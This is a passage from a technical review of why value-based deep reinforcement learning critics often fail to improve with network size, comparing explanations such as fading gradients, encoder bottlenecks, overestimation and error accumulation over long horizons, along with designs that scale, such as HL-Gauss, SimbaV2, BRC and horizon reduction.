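### Gradients that fade with depth

In gradient descent, every layer learns from a signal that passes backward from the output, and each layer on the way multiplies that signal by some factor. If every layer halves it, only about a thousandth is left after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of the loss of scaling to this problem.

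PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neither a target network nor stored experience, was trained on Atari games with networks of 2.4 million to 80 million parameters. On two games, only shallow networks scored well, and the gradients in deeper ones shrank towards zero. Parameter count alone does little to explain this result, because adding layers adds relatively few parameters. The deepest network at the smallest width had only 4.5 million parameters, while the shallowest at the greatest width had 27.7 million. DQN and Rainbow also got worse as their networks grew.

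Deeper networks had more dormant neurons and a lower effective rank, measured on the last hidden layer as Kumar and colleagues did. This is direct evidence that rank can be lower in larger networks, but the deeper networks may have had a lower rank before training. Gulcehre and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rank falls from each layer to the next in an untrained network. Finding out how much rank a network lost during training requires comparing its rank before and after.

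Gulcehre and colleagues trained ReLU networks with between 2 and 16 layers on small diagnostic tasks. The rank dropped to a minimal value at every depth, yet the deeper networks performed worse than the two-layer one, so differences in rank could not have caused that gap.

Gradients can also shrink without bootstrapping. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same range of dense layers. Networks of every size learned well and kept stable gradients when the labels stayed fixed. When the labels were periodically reshuffled, gradients shrank with depth and width, and only the shallow networks partly recovered after each change. Changing targets were enough to make larger networks do worse, even though none came from the network itself. PPO, whose actor has no bootstrapped targets, also collapsed as its networks grew on two simulated control tasks.

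Two remedies let PQN grow without collapsing. One feeds the image encoder's output directly into every later block of layers, which gives gradients a short path back to the encoder. The other replaces the usual optimiser with Kron, which adapts each step to an estimate of the loss's curvature. Together they improved PQN on 90% of the Atari games tested, with a median gain of 83%, and PPO on 84% of the games, with a median gain of 31%.

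These gains don't show whether fading gradients or low rank was the main problem, because each remedy could help with both. Connections from the encoder carry varied features directly to the later layers. Kron can speed up learning along weak directions of the feature matrix, where plain gradient descent is slowest. With an exact curvature estimate and fixed features, the output weights would learn equally fast in every direction, and small singular values would matter much less.

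### The connection between image encoder and dense layers

In networks that play from screen images, the trouble may lie in the connection between the image encoder and the dense layer after it. The encoder turns the image into a grid of positions, with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The network flattens this grid into a list and passes it to the dense layer, where each neuron has a weight for every number in the list. A grid of 10 by 10 positions with 32 channels gives 3,200 numbers, so a dense layer of 512 neurons needs about 1.6 million weights. A layer four times as wide, with 2,048 neurons, needs about 6.6 million.

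Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this connection the bottleneck. When they widened a whole Rainbow network fourfold, its scores fell, and most of the dormant neurons were in the dense part. They then widened only the first dense layer until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one. Scores fell by almost the same amount, so the loss didn't require widening the encoder.

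Their remedy, global average pooling, averages each channel over all positions before the dense layer. In the example above, this leaves 32 numbers instead of 3,200, so the original dense layer needs only 16,384 weights. With pooling, Rainbow's scores improved as the dense layer grew to eight times its usual width. Adding another dense layer hurt the ordinary network but not the pooled one. The pooled networks also had fewer dormant neurons and shorter feature vectors.

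Sokar and Castro did not measure rank, but the success of their remedy, pooling, is hard to reconcile with the idea that large networks struggle mainly because their features span too few directions. Pooling restricts the dense layer's input to one direction per channel. The layer's activation function can raise the rank of its output, so pooling does not strictly limit the rank of the final features. Still, a much narrower input helped large networks, and fixed bottlenecks similarly did little harm in Todorov and Sabatelli's experiments. Extra encoder layers helped too, even though they made the network deeper. The quality of the information reaching the dense layer seems to matter more than the amount.

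Removing weights at random can have a similar effect. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deleted a fixed share of the weights once, before training, and found that these sparse networks could be scaled up further than dense ones. Sokar and Castro argue that such methods work by thinning out the bottleneck. They got higher scores when they applied several kinds of sparsity to the dense part alone than when they also applied it to the encoder. But Ma and colleagues also found benefits beyond image-based tasks. The bottleneck can't explain gains in networks without an image encoder, or the losses of the OGBench critics, which receive lists of numbers rather than images.

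### Values that reinforce themselves

Another explanation for unstable Q-learning is that the maximum in the target tends to select overestimated values. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that starts with a reward and inflates values further.

Suppose an agent presses "left" in one state, receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state that looks nearly the same. Training raises the value of "left" in the first state. The value of "left" also rises in the second state, because the two states have similar features and share the output weights for that action. The next target for the first state uses the highest action value in the second state, which is now more likely to be the value of "left", so the value in the first state rises again.

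If the two values always move together, each round turns an estimate q into 1 + γq. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the estimate climbs from 1 to 1.99, then to 2.97, and reaches 63 after 100 rounds. It approaches r / (1 − γ), which is 100 here, even if the reward comes only once and the correct value is 1. This inflation is bounded, whereas aligned features that differ in length can make values grow without limit.

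In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the action selected for the target often matched the action just taken. Random choices among 18 actions would match in about two of the 32 transitions in each batch, and the observed counts were consistently higher. Some of these matches may have been correct, since a good agent also repeats many actions. To break the loop, they barred the target from reusing the same action after a positive reward. This clearly improved scores in Alien but made little difference in three other games, and in some cases the agent did slightly better without the rule. The rule makes the target too low whenever repeating the action is best.

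Chen and colleagues varied how many networks they trained together and how often they reused data, but not the size of each network. A larger network might weaken the loop by learning to tell the two states apart, or strengthen it by fitting the inflated targets more closely. Overestimation is therefore a rival explanation for instability in Q-learning, but not yet for the loss of scaling.

### Small networks with worse targets

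Some experiments showed the opposite of the third premise. For *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained critics between 256 and 4,096 neurons wide on simulated robot tasks, with new data arriving throughout. They used BRO and SimbaV2, two methods based on SAC whose critics include normalisation and other stabilising features. They also varied the batch size from 4 to 4,096 and the number of updates per observation from one to eight.

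To check for overfitting, Fu and colleagues measured how far the critic's predictions were from the bootstrapped targets, both on the training data and on transitions held back from training. On a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, larger batches lowered the training error for critics of every size. But in critics 256 or 512 neurons wide, the error on held-back transitions stopped falling or rose as batches grew. They call this TD-overfitting, after temporal-difference learning. Wider critics could use larger batches without it.

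Their explanation is that a small network has to use the same features for many states and actions. Fitting one target therefore changes the predictions for other inputs, and those predictions become the next targets. A large batch makes each update more precise, so the network moves more directly towards bad targets. A larger network can keep its predictions for different inputs separate.

An experiment with a second critic supports the view that the targets matter most. This "passive" critic learned from the main critic's targets but had no influence on them. When the main critic was 512 neurons wide, even a passive critic with a width of 2,048 had a high error on held-out transitions. A passive critic only 512 neurons wide fitted its targets quite well when the main critic's width was 2,048.

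Larger networks also needed less data to reach a given score. Fu and colleagues fitted the amount of data with the formula

data needed = minimum + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

where σ is the number of updates per observation, N is the model size, and the other constants depend on the task and the score. The formula can't represent harm from size, because its last term always shrinks as N grows. It nevertheless predicted the data needed with an average error of 10% on the settings used for fitting and 18% on settings outside their range, which would be unlikely if larger critics had done much worse.

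An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), is weaker evidence on size because it varied data and computation but kept the model size constant. It showed that small runs can predict how much data and computation a larger run will need. Making more updates per observation predictably reduced the data required, provided that the batch size and learning rate were lowered accordingly. This matters for rank collapse because more frequent updates had lowered both rank and scores in the Atari experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

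### What differs between the settings

The results conflict less once the kind of network and the kind of growth are set side by side.

| Critic and task | What grew | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, Ant robot, new data | Width | Better |
| Plain network, Ant robot, new data | Depth | Usually worse |
| Transformer, robot tasks, fixed data | Width | Much worse at the largest size |
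| Atari network with PQN, new data | Depth | Much worse |
| Atari network with Rainbow, new data | First dense layer | Worse |
| Stabilised network, robot tasks, new data | Width | Better |

Fu and colleagues chose BRO and SimbaV2 because earlier work had shown that they scale well. Their results show that bootstrapping is compatible with scaling, but not that enlarging an ordinary critic will improve it. They note that naive enlargement often makes training diverge. Stabilising features are not always enough to prevent problems, either. Creus Castanyer and colleagues enlarged Simba, a related design with normalisation and skip connections, in both width and depth. On difficult walking and running tasks, it got worse with its default optimiser but improved with the Kron optimiser.

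The supply of data may also matter. An agent that keeps acting can try an action it has overvalued and correct its estimate from the result. The OGBench critics were trained only on a fixed dataset, so training could not correct such errors. Their tasks also take many steps, which gives errors in the targets more chances to accumulate.

The studies also differ in batch size. Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size grew with network size and, with eight updates per observation, varied about fortyfold across their models. Dong and colleagues used batches of 256 for TQL at every size, and Sokar and Castro used 32 for Rainbow. These choices may have put their largest networks at a disadvantage, but the effect is probably too small to explain a fall from 46% to 6%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, critics trained with batches eight to sixteen times smaller than the predicted best needed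 about 52% more data but still reached the target score.

### Whether rank falls as networks grow

Creus Castanyer and colleagues come closest to showing that rank falls with size at a fixed training budget. They trained networks of different depths with the same algorithm, presumably for the same amount of training, and the deeper ones had lower effective rank and lower scores. But their result doesn't separate rank lost during training from rank that was low at the start. It also doesn't show that bootstrapping caused the difference, since their classifiers trained on changing labels also got worse with depth.

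The evidence is weaker still for width. Added width hurt performance most clearly in the transformer critics of Dong and colleagues and the Rainbow networks of Sokar and Castro, but neither study measured feature rank. Wider critics did better in the experiments of Ota and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues. The claim that bootstrapping makes larger networks lose more rank therefore remains unproven, and for width there is not even a clear correlation to support it.

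## Designs that keep bootstrapping and still improve with size

Several research groups have built value networks that improve with size while still training on bootstrapped targets. Their experiments often removed one component of a design at a time, which gives some evidence about why earlier networks failed to scale. If low rank was the main obstacle, the successful changes should work by preserving more directions in the features. But they might also work by limiting the range of gradients and predicted values, regardless of rank.

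### Predicting a distribution over bins

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) treats value learning as classification instead of fitting one number per action with squared error. The network outputs probabilities over a set of value bins, and the Q-value is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

The target is the same bootstrapped number as before, but it must first be converted into probabilities over the bins. Suppose the bins lie at whole numbers and the target is 5.2. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two nearest bins so that the average equals the target. Bin 5 gets 0.8 and bin 6 gets 0.2, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. HL-Gauss centres a bell curve on 5.2 and gives each bin the share of the curve's area that falls inside it. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.75 bins, as do most of the experiments.

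| Bin | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| HL-Gauss | 1% | 16% | 48% | 30% | 4% |

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities p and the predicted probabilities p̂:

loss = −Σ p log p̂

The network computes its probabilities from one raw output per bin, using a function called softmax. The gradient for each raw output is p̂ − p, which lies between −1 and 1. With squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so a prediction that is off by 50 produces a gradient 50 times as large as one that is off by 1. The bins also limit the predicted values, because an average can't be higher than the highest bin.

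When DQN played 60 Atari games online, HL-Gauss scored well above squared error, but two-hot scored below it. Classification alone was therefore not enough to beat squared error, and spreading the probability over neighbouring bins mattered too.

The clearest effect on scaling came from training one agent on 63 variants of the game Asteroids. The networks ranged from under 2 million parameters to a 44-million-parameter ResNet, an image network with many layers and skip connections. Scores fell markedly in the larger networks when they were trained with squared error, but kept rising slightly beyond the 18-layer ResNet with HL-Gauss. Farebrother and colleagues also trained a 60-million-parameter transformer on recorded robot tasks, where HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67% over squared error, but they tried only one size.

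HL-Gauss also helped transformers of up to 270 million parameters learn chess values computed by the Stockfish engine, and did better than targets that put all the probability in one bin. The Stockfish values were fixed in advance, so not all of the method's benefits depend on bootstrapping.

### ResNets and features of fixed length

In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal, Geng and colleagues (2022) trained one network to play 40 Atari games from recordings. They started from the offline method CQL and replaced the usual small network with ResNets of up to 80 million parameters. They also used C51, an older classification method. It too has bins and a cross-entropy loss, but it predicts how the total reward varies between episodes instead of spreading out a single target.

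Their other change was feature normalisation, which scales each state's feature vector to length 1. The dot product of two successive feature vectors then can't exceed 1, which prevents the unlimited growth that DR3 was designed to stop.

Normalising the features makes a low rank more harmful, though it doesn't guarantee a high one. The feature vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) differ only in length, so a network without normalisation can still give the three states different values. Normalisation turns all three into roughly (0.45, 0.89), so the network gives the states the same value. A normalised network therefore has to use different directions for states that need different values, and training may favour keeping those directions.

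The researchers tested feature normalisation on six games. The scores are medians, as a percentage of human performance.

| Network | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.4% | 98.0% |

Normalisation helped at every size, but scores also rose with size without it. It was therefore not what made scaling possible here.

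The classification loss helped the biggest network most. Across all 40 games, switching from squared error to C51 raised the median score from 41.1% to 53.5% with ResNet-50, and from 59.5% to 98.9% with ResNet-101. The larger network did better even with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues later used HL-Gauss in the same setting and improved on the best earlier result by about 45%. They describe squared error as typically levelling off beyond ResNet-34, but they averaged the middle half of the games instead of taking the median, which may explain why their description differs from the earlier results.

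Whether performance rose or fell with network size depended most on the choice of image network. With IMPALA networks, which are common in reinforcement learning, CQL got worse as the network grew. So did a supervised method that learns to pick actions leading to a given return and uses no bootstrapping. Kumar, Geng and colleagues therefore attribute the poor scaling largely to the IMPALA networks themselves. The researchers' ResNets also multiply the encoder's output by learned weights for each position before flattening it. This changes the connection between encoder and dense layer that Sokar and Castro later identified as a bottleneck.

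The large networks also learned well from mediocre data. On recordings that averaged 51% of human level, the method reached 77.8%, while a supervised transformer with more than twice as many parameters reached 30.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, because training the models took a lot of compute.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces one large layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and learns how to divide the input among them. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues, 2024) uses one in place of the dense layer after the image encoder in DQN and Rainbow.

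The mixture treats each position in the encoder's output as a separate token instead of flattening the output, so a 10 by 10 grid with 32 channels becomes 100 tokens of 32 numbers each. In Soft MoE, the version that worked best, each expert receives weighted averages of all the tokens, so its input is only 32 numbers at a time. The layer then combines the experts' outputs into a new set of tokens. Training adjusts the weights used for both averaging and combining.

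With Soft MoE, Rainbow's score on 20 Atari games rose by 20% as the number of experts grew from one to eight. Widening the ordinary dense layer eightfold lowered the score by about 40%. Each setting had five runs.

The extra parameters do not explain the gain. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues made each expert smaller, so that the layer had about as many parameters as the original one, Rainbow's performance hardly changed. Treating the whole encoder output as one token worked worst of the three ways they tried to divide it. Both results fit Sokar and Castro's diagnosis of a bottleneck at this connection.

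Besides the usual rank of the features, this study measured the rank of a table containing the dot product of every pair of gradients from different transitions. A low rank in this table means that many transitions push the weights in the same few directions. Networks with experts had a higher rank than the ordinary network on both measures. They also had almost no dormant neurons, and their feature vectors stayed short. The batches held only 32 transitions, so the rank could not exceed 32.

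But higher rank did not always come with better scaling. Top1-MoE, a variant that sends each token to a single expert, had similarly healthy internal measurements, yet its scores did not improve with more experts. The agent with the highest gradient rank was also not the best performer. Obando-Ceron and colleagues therefore do not claim that the higher rank caused the better performance.

Farebrother and colleagues later combined Soft MoE with HL-Gauss, a classification loss, in DQN. HL-Gauss raised scores by about 30% regardless of the number of experts. Adding experts produced a similar upward trend with either loss, so the scaling in this case came from the change to the network.

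### Limiting the length of the weights

Even when features are normalised, the weights that produce them can keep growing, which slows learning. A training step of length 0.1 changes a weight vector of length 1 by 10%, but a vector of length 10 by only 1%. If the weights in some layers grow faster than in others, those layers almost stop learning while the rest still change quickly.

SimbaV2, the critic design that Fu and colleagues used in their scaling experiments, prevents this by rescaling each weight vector to length 1 after every training step. It also rescales the features to length 1 after each block of layers. Separate learned factors let the network adjust the scale where needed. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design as a successor to Simba.

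Normalising the raw observations in this way would lose information, since (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). SimbaV2 therefore appends a constant to each observation before normalising it. With the default constant of 3, the two observations become about (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83), so the network can still distinguish them.

SimbaV2 also predicts a distribution over bins, as C51 does, and divides rewards by a running estimate of how much the returns vary. This scaling keeps targets at a similar scale across tasks with very different rewards.

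During training, the lengths of Simba's features, weights and gradients fluctuated widely, and the relative size of training steps rose in the encoder while it fell in the output layers. In SimbaV2, all of these measures stayed stable. Lee and colleagues then widened the critic from 128 to 1,024 neurons, increasing its parameters from 0.3 million to 17.8 million. On seven hard tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, both designs improved with size. On five other humanoid tasks, Simba levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving.

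SimbaV2 also benefited from more updates per observation, unlike Kumar and colleagues' Atari agents. Its average normalised score over 57 robot-control tasks rose from 0.848 with one update to 0.892 with two and 0.911 with eight. Periodically resetting the weights, a common remedy for loss of plasticity, slightly lowered its scores.

The table shows the effect of removing single components at two updates per observation.

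| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 0.892 |
| Squared error instead of bins | 0.846 |
| No reward scaling | 0.852 |
| No normalisation of the input | 0.809 |

These differences are fairly small compared with their uncertainty of about 0.03 to 0.06, and all the versions were the same size. In a test more informative about scaling, a variant that kept the bins and reward scaling but did not normalise features and weights stopped improving when it made more updates per observation. This suggests that the normalisation allowed more training. Lee and colleagues did not run the same test across network sizes in their main experiments.

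### Reaching a billion parameters

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, training value networks of up to one billion parameters with bootstrapped targets. Their method, BRC, uses a cross-entropy loss to train BRO's critic network, which has skip connections and layer normalisation. One network learns many tasks at once, and a short list of learned numbers, called a task embedding, identifies each task.

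When one network learns many tasks, differences in the scale of their values become a serious problem. Suppose correct values are around 10 in one task and around 1,000 in another, and the predictions in both are 10% too low. The errors are then 1 and 100, so with squared error the gradient from the second task is 100 times as large. BRC divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved on it so far, and its cross-entropy loss evens out the gradients further. In experiments on nine humanoid tasks, normalising the returns while keeping the squared error only partly reduced the imbalance.

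The ordinary SAC critic got worse as it grew, whether it learned one task or nine. BRC improved with size in both cases, but its gains ended at around 64 million parameters with a single task and continued beyond 250 million with several. On a set of 80 tasks with 12 kinds of robot body, larger networks needed less data to reach a given score, across sizes of 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and one billion parameters. The largest needed almost 100 times fewer transitions to match the final score of TD-MPC2, a method that learns a model of the environment from recordings.

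To compare the components, Nauman and colleagues trained agents with every combination of the larger critic, the cross-entropy loss and the task embeddings. They then calculated each component's Shapley value, which is the average gain from adding it, taken over all the orders in which the components could be added. The larger critic accounted for 62% of the total gain. But this component also included the normalisation and skip connections that make the extra parameters usable, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

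As the network grew, the gradients of different tasks also conflicted less often. Two gradients conflict when they point in opposing directions, so a step that helps one task hurts the other. The drop in conflicts is consistent with the idea that larger networks keep more separate directions for different tasks, and with Fu and colleagues' explanation that small networks have to share features between too many inputs. But the frequency of conflicts doesn't measure how many directions the last layer uses.

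BRC still did worse on fixed datasets. On the 80-task set, BRC with new data scored nearly 20% higher than an offline version, which was trained only on recordings and had an added loss for imitating them. The offline version did slightly worse than TD-MPC2. The online success of a billion-parameter critic is therefore not evidence that the same recipe would work on the recorded tasks where Dong and colleagues saw large critics fail.

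### Computing one value in several steps

A value network can also use more computation without more parameters. In *floq*, Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues (2025) built a critic that starts from a random number and applies the same network repeatedly to move it towards the Q-value in small steps, much as flow-matching image generators turn noise into a picture.

Suppose the random starting number is 2 and the bootstrapped target is 5.5. The network should output the difference, 3.5. With four steps, each step adds a quarter of this, so the number goes from 2 to 2.875, 3.75, 4.625 and finally 5.5. floq trains the network at random points between the start and the bootstrapped target, so every part of the path has its own training target. At 3.75, halfway along, the network is trained to output 3.5.

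If all paths were straight, the intermediate steps would add nothing, because a network that predicted the correct distance at the start could cover it in one step. Extra steps help when the network's output changes along the path, so that later steps can correct earlier ones. Agrawalla and colleagues found that without such changes, floq behaved like an ordinary critic. To avoid this, they drew the starting numbers from a wide range and gave the network a more detailed representation of its position on the path.

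The additional targets contain no additional outside signal. They all come from the same bootstrapped target of 5.5.

On 50 OGBench tasks, floq succeeded 56% of the time with default settings. FQL, which learns its policy in a similar way but has an ordinary critic, succeeded 47% of the time. On the five hardest groups of tasks, floq averaged 34% and FQL averaged 21%. Averaging eight ordinary critics used as much computation as eight steps of floq but scored lower. Deeper critics with skip connections also scored lower than floq on two hard mazes.

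Another experiment separated the benefit of the extra steps from that of the unusual training task. It used a restricted version of floq that trained the network only at the start of the path and took a single step.

| Task | Ordinary critic | One-step floq | Full floq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium maze | 58% | 94% | 98% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 11% | 39% | 86% |
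| Two cubes | 36% | 38% | 72% |

In the humanoid mazes, the network achieved most of the gain with only one step. It still had to predict the distance to the target from many starting numbers, and Agrawalla and colleagues suggest that these extra predictions improve its features. Additional steps mattered more on the other two tasks.

Taking more steps usually helped, but in the giant maze 8 and 16 steps did worse than 4. Enlarging the network worked less well. Agrawalla and colleagues used a two-layer network on the cube tasks because training was unstable with four layers, and Dong and colleagues later found that floq also did worse with a much larger critic. So floq improves with more computation per prediction, within limits, but there is no evidence that it solves the problems that come with adding parameters.

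### Predicting the next features

Another way to train features is to make them useful for predicting what happens next. In self-prediction, one network maps each state to features, and a second network, the predictor, is trained to predict the next state's features from the current state's. The first network also produces the targets, so this is bootstrapping too, but with features instead of values.

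Self-prediction can fail by giving every state the same features, which makes the next features perfectly predictable and the error zero. In practice, this collapse often doesn't happen, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that it cannot happen under certain conditions.

Let Φ be the feature matrix with one row per state, and let P be a linear predictor. The prediction error matrix E is ΦP minus the expected next features. The proof requires that the predictor always be the best possible one for the current features, and that training treat the next features as fixed targets, so that no gradient passes through them.

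If all states count equally, the best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, so ΦᵀE = 0. Gradient descent changes the features in proportion to −EPᵀ. The effect on the matrix ΦᵀΦ is then proportional to

−ΦᵀEPᵀ − PEᵀΦ = 0

The matrix ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of Φ, so the singular values and the effective rank don't change either. The features can rotate towards directions that are easier to predict, but they can't lose dimensions.

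This self-made target provably leaves the rank unchanged, which again shows that bootstrapping by itself does not have to lower it. But the proof assumes very small training steps and separate, freely adjustable features for each state. In a deep network, changing the features of one state also changes those of others, and a predictor that lags behind the features breaks the first condition. The result also doesn't guarantee a high rank, because features that start with few directions will keep few.

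MR.Q (Fujimoto et al., 2025) trains its features to predict the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends, then learns values from these features with bootstrapped targets. Only the first of the three tasks is self-prediction. The other two use targets from the data, so the features also learn from a signal the model didn't produce.

In Lee and colleagues' comparison on the seven hard dog and humanoid tasks, MR.Q scored 0.723, SimbaV2 0.729 and plain SAC 0.136. Better features can evidently work as well on these tasks as strict limits on weights, but these scores don't show how either method's performance changes with model size.

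### Rank, gradients or something else

Of the scaling studies above, only Obando-Ceron and colleagues report rank among their main results, and their Top1-MoE networks had a higher rank but did not improve with size. For the other designs, the argument that rank helps scaling is indirect. Normalising features discourages the loss of directions, and the prediction tasks in floq and MR.Q may lead a network to keep directions that aren't needed to fit the current values.

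There is more evidence that stable gradients and value scales help. SimbaV2 held them steady and kept improving where Simba levelled off, and BRC's loss evened them out between tasks. But stable gradients could be a result of good training as well as a cause. Removing normalisation also changes many things at once, including how easily a network can lose directions.

Farebrother and colleagues tested a simple version of the explanation. They kept the bins and the softmax, which limit both the predicted values and the gradients at the output, but trained with squared error. This did no better than ordinary squared error, either online or offline, so the cross-entropy loss must contribute something beyond these limits.

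Part of the benefit appears to come from better features. After training Atari networks with different losses, the same researchers froze each network up to its last hidden layer and trained a linear output layer from scratch to play the game. Features from the HL-Gauss networks gave the best results. This test measures whether the features support good value estimates, which matters more for performance than how many directions they have. It does not show whether the better features had a higher rank.

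Two other experiments show when classification helps. Atari benchmarks usually repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. When Farebrother and colleagues removed this randomness, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well in online training. In offline training, HL-Gauss lost most of its advantage when the target used the next action recorded in the data instead of the one with the highest predicted value.

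That second change keeps bootstrapping but removes the changing policy and the reliance on actions that may be missing from the dataset. The DR3 experiments showed the same dividing line for the alignment of successive features. Classification therefore seems to help mainly with noisy targets and the choice of the next action, rather than with all self-generated targets.

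## Designs that shorten or remove bootstrapping

The scalable designs described so far keep the bootstrapped target and change the network, the loss or the data. Another option is to put fewer predictions between a state and the real rewards that determine its value. Seohong Park, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for this in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* in June 2025. He argues that Q-learning scales poorly because errors in its targets accumulate over the horizon, the number of steps a task takes.

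### How small errors add up

Suppose that each fit leaves an error of at most e. In the last state of an episode, the value is then wrong by up to e. The target for the state before it contains that value multiplied by γ, and fitting the target adds another e, so the error can reach e + γe. Over a long episode, the worst case is

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

With bootstrapping, a fitting error of e accumulates to 100e at a discount factor of 0.99 and to 1,000e at 0.999. Park suggests that this accumulation is why researchers almost never use discount factors above 0.999. A Monte Carlo target contains no predictions, so its fitting error stays at e.

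The worst case requires all the errors to have the same sign. Independent errors of typical size e would partly cancel, and their total would typically be about 7e at a discount factor of 0.99. But the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select overestimates, so the errors are not independent noise.

Unlike the rank-collapse explanation, this argument does not involve the network's features. A network that used all 512 of its directions could still pass errors from state to state. In the kernel model, whose features never changed, an estimate 50 steps before the reward was about 40% too low. The two problems can also combine, because a network with too few directions makes larger fitting errors.

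Park's claim concerns harder tasks, roughly those that need more than 100 meaningful decisions. He distinguishes scaling to harder tasks from training one network on more tasks, which earlier studies had shown to work. He also notes that AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero mastered board games without bootstrapped value targets. That is weak evidence, because those systems could also generate as many new games as they needed.

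### A lock with thousands of states

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests the argument on an artificial task that works like a combination lock. The lock has 256 to 4,096 states in a random order. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the correct values are easy to calculate.

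The researchers compared ordinary DQN with a version that uses 64-step targets, a longer form of the multi-step targets in data-efficient Rainbow. For n steps, the target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q⁻(sₙ, a)

The value of the first state in the longest lock depends on about 4,096 successive fits with one-step targets, but only about 64 with 64-step targets. Each version trained on data that evenly covered its own kind of target.

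As the lock got longer, one-step DQN's success rate fell faster than 64-step DQN's. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but one-step DQN's values were much less accurate, and their error grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with a network of the default size, so one-step DQN's problem was not a shortage of parameters.

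### A billion recorded transitions

Park and colleagues then used four of the hardest simulated robot tasks they could build from OGBench: moving eight cubes, solving puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and left out test goals that differed too much from the data.

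None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them scored 0% on the eight-cube task. On easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, they generally improved with more data. The same script produced the recordings for the easier and harder versions, which suggests that the kind of data was not the problem.

Larger networks did not solve the problem either. Enlarging SAC+BC, a version of SAC that also imitates the recorded actions, by a factor of 35, to 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell. Transformers, skip connections, ten Q-networks instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training also failed to fix the problem across all four tasks. An early trial of HL-Gauss, the classification loss that had helped larger networks on Atari, brought no significant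 improvement. All the networks already used layer normalisation.

Longer targets made a large difference. The table shows success rates on the puzzle with 20 buttons.

| Method | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, one-step targets | 17% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| SAC+BC, 25-step targets | 0% | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| SHARSA | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |

With one-step targets, the agent succeeded on only one of the five test goals, however much data it had. With 25-step targets, it needed more than a million transitions to succeed at all, but then improved on every goal. The network was the same size in both cases. At a discount factor of 0.999, going from one step to 25 lowers the worst-case error from 1,000e to about 40e.

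SHARSA, the researchers' own method, also divides the agent's decisions into two levels. A high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. A low-level policy then imitates recorded behaviour to reach it. The value function is still trained on bootstrapped targets, but each target spans that many steps and uses the value of the recorded behaviour instead of the value of the best next action.

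On the eight-cube task, value errors were only part of the problem. SAC+BC scored 0% even with 50-step targets, while SHARSA reached 21% with a billion transitions. A two-level policy that only imitated the recordings and had no value function reached 27%. Park and colleagues explain that the right action for a distant goal can be very hard to learn even when the values are correct, and that a nearby subgoal makes the choice simpler. In the humanoid maze, however, 50-step SAC+BC succeeded 91% of the time with 100 million transitions, compared with 53% for SHARSA and 36% for one-step SAC+BC.

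Longer targets include whatever the recorded agent did in between, even if it acted poorly. If a robot drops a cube and spends 30 steps picking it up again, a 50-step target counts the delay against the action before the drop, although a better agent would not have dropped the cube. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to identify the best policy. Park also notes that these methods reduce the accumulation only by a constant factor. With 50-step targets, a task that is twice as long still needs twice as many successive fits.

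### Learning values by classifying futures

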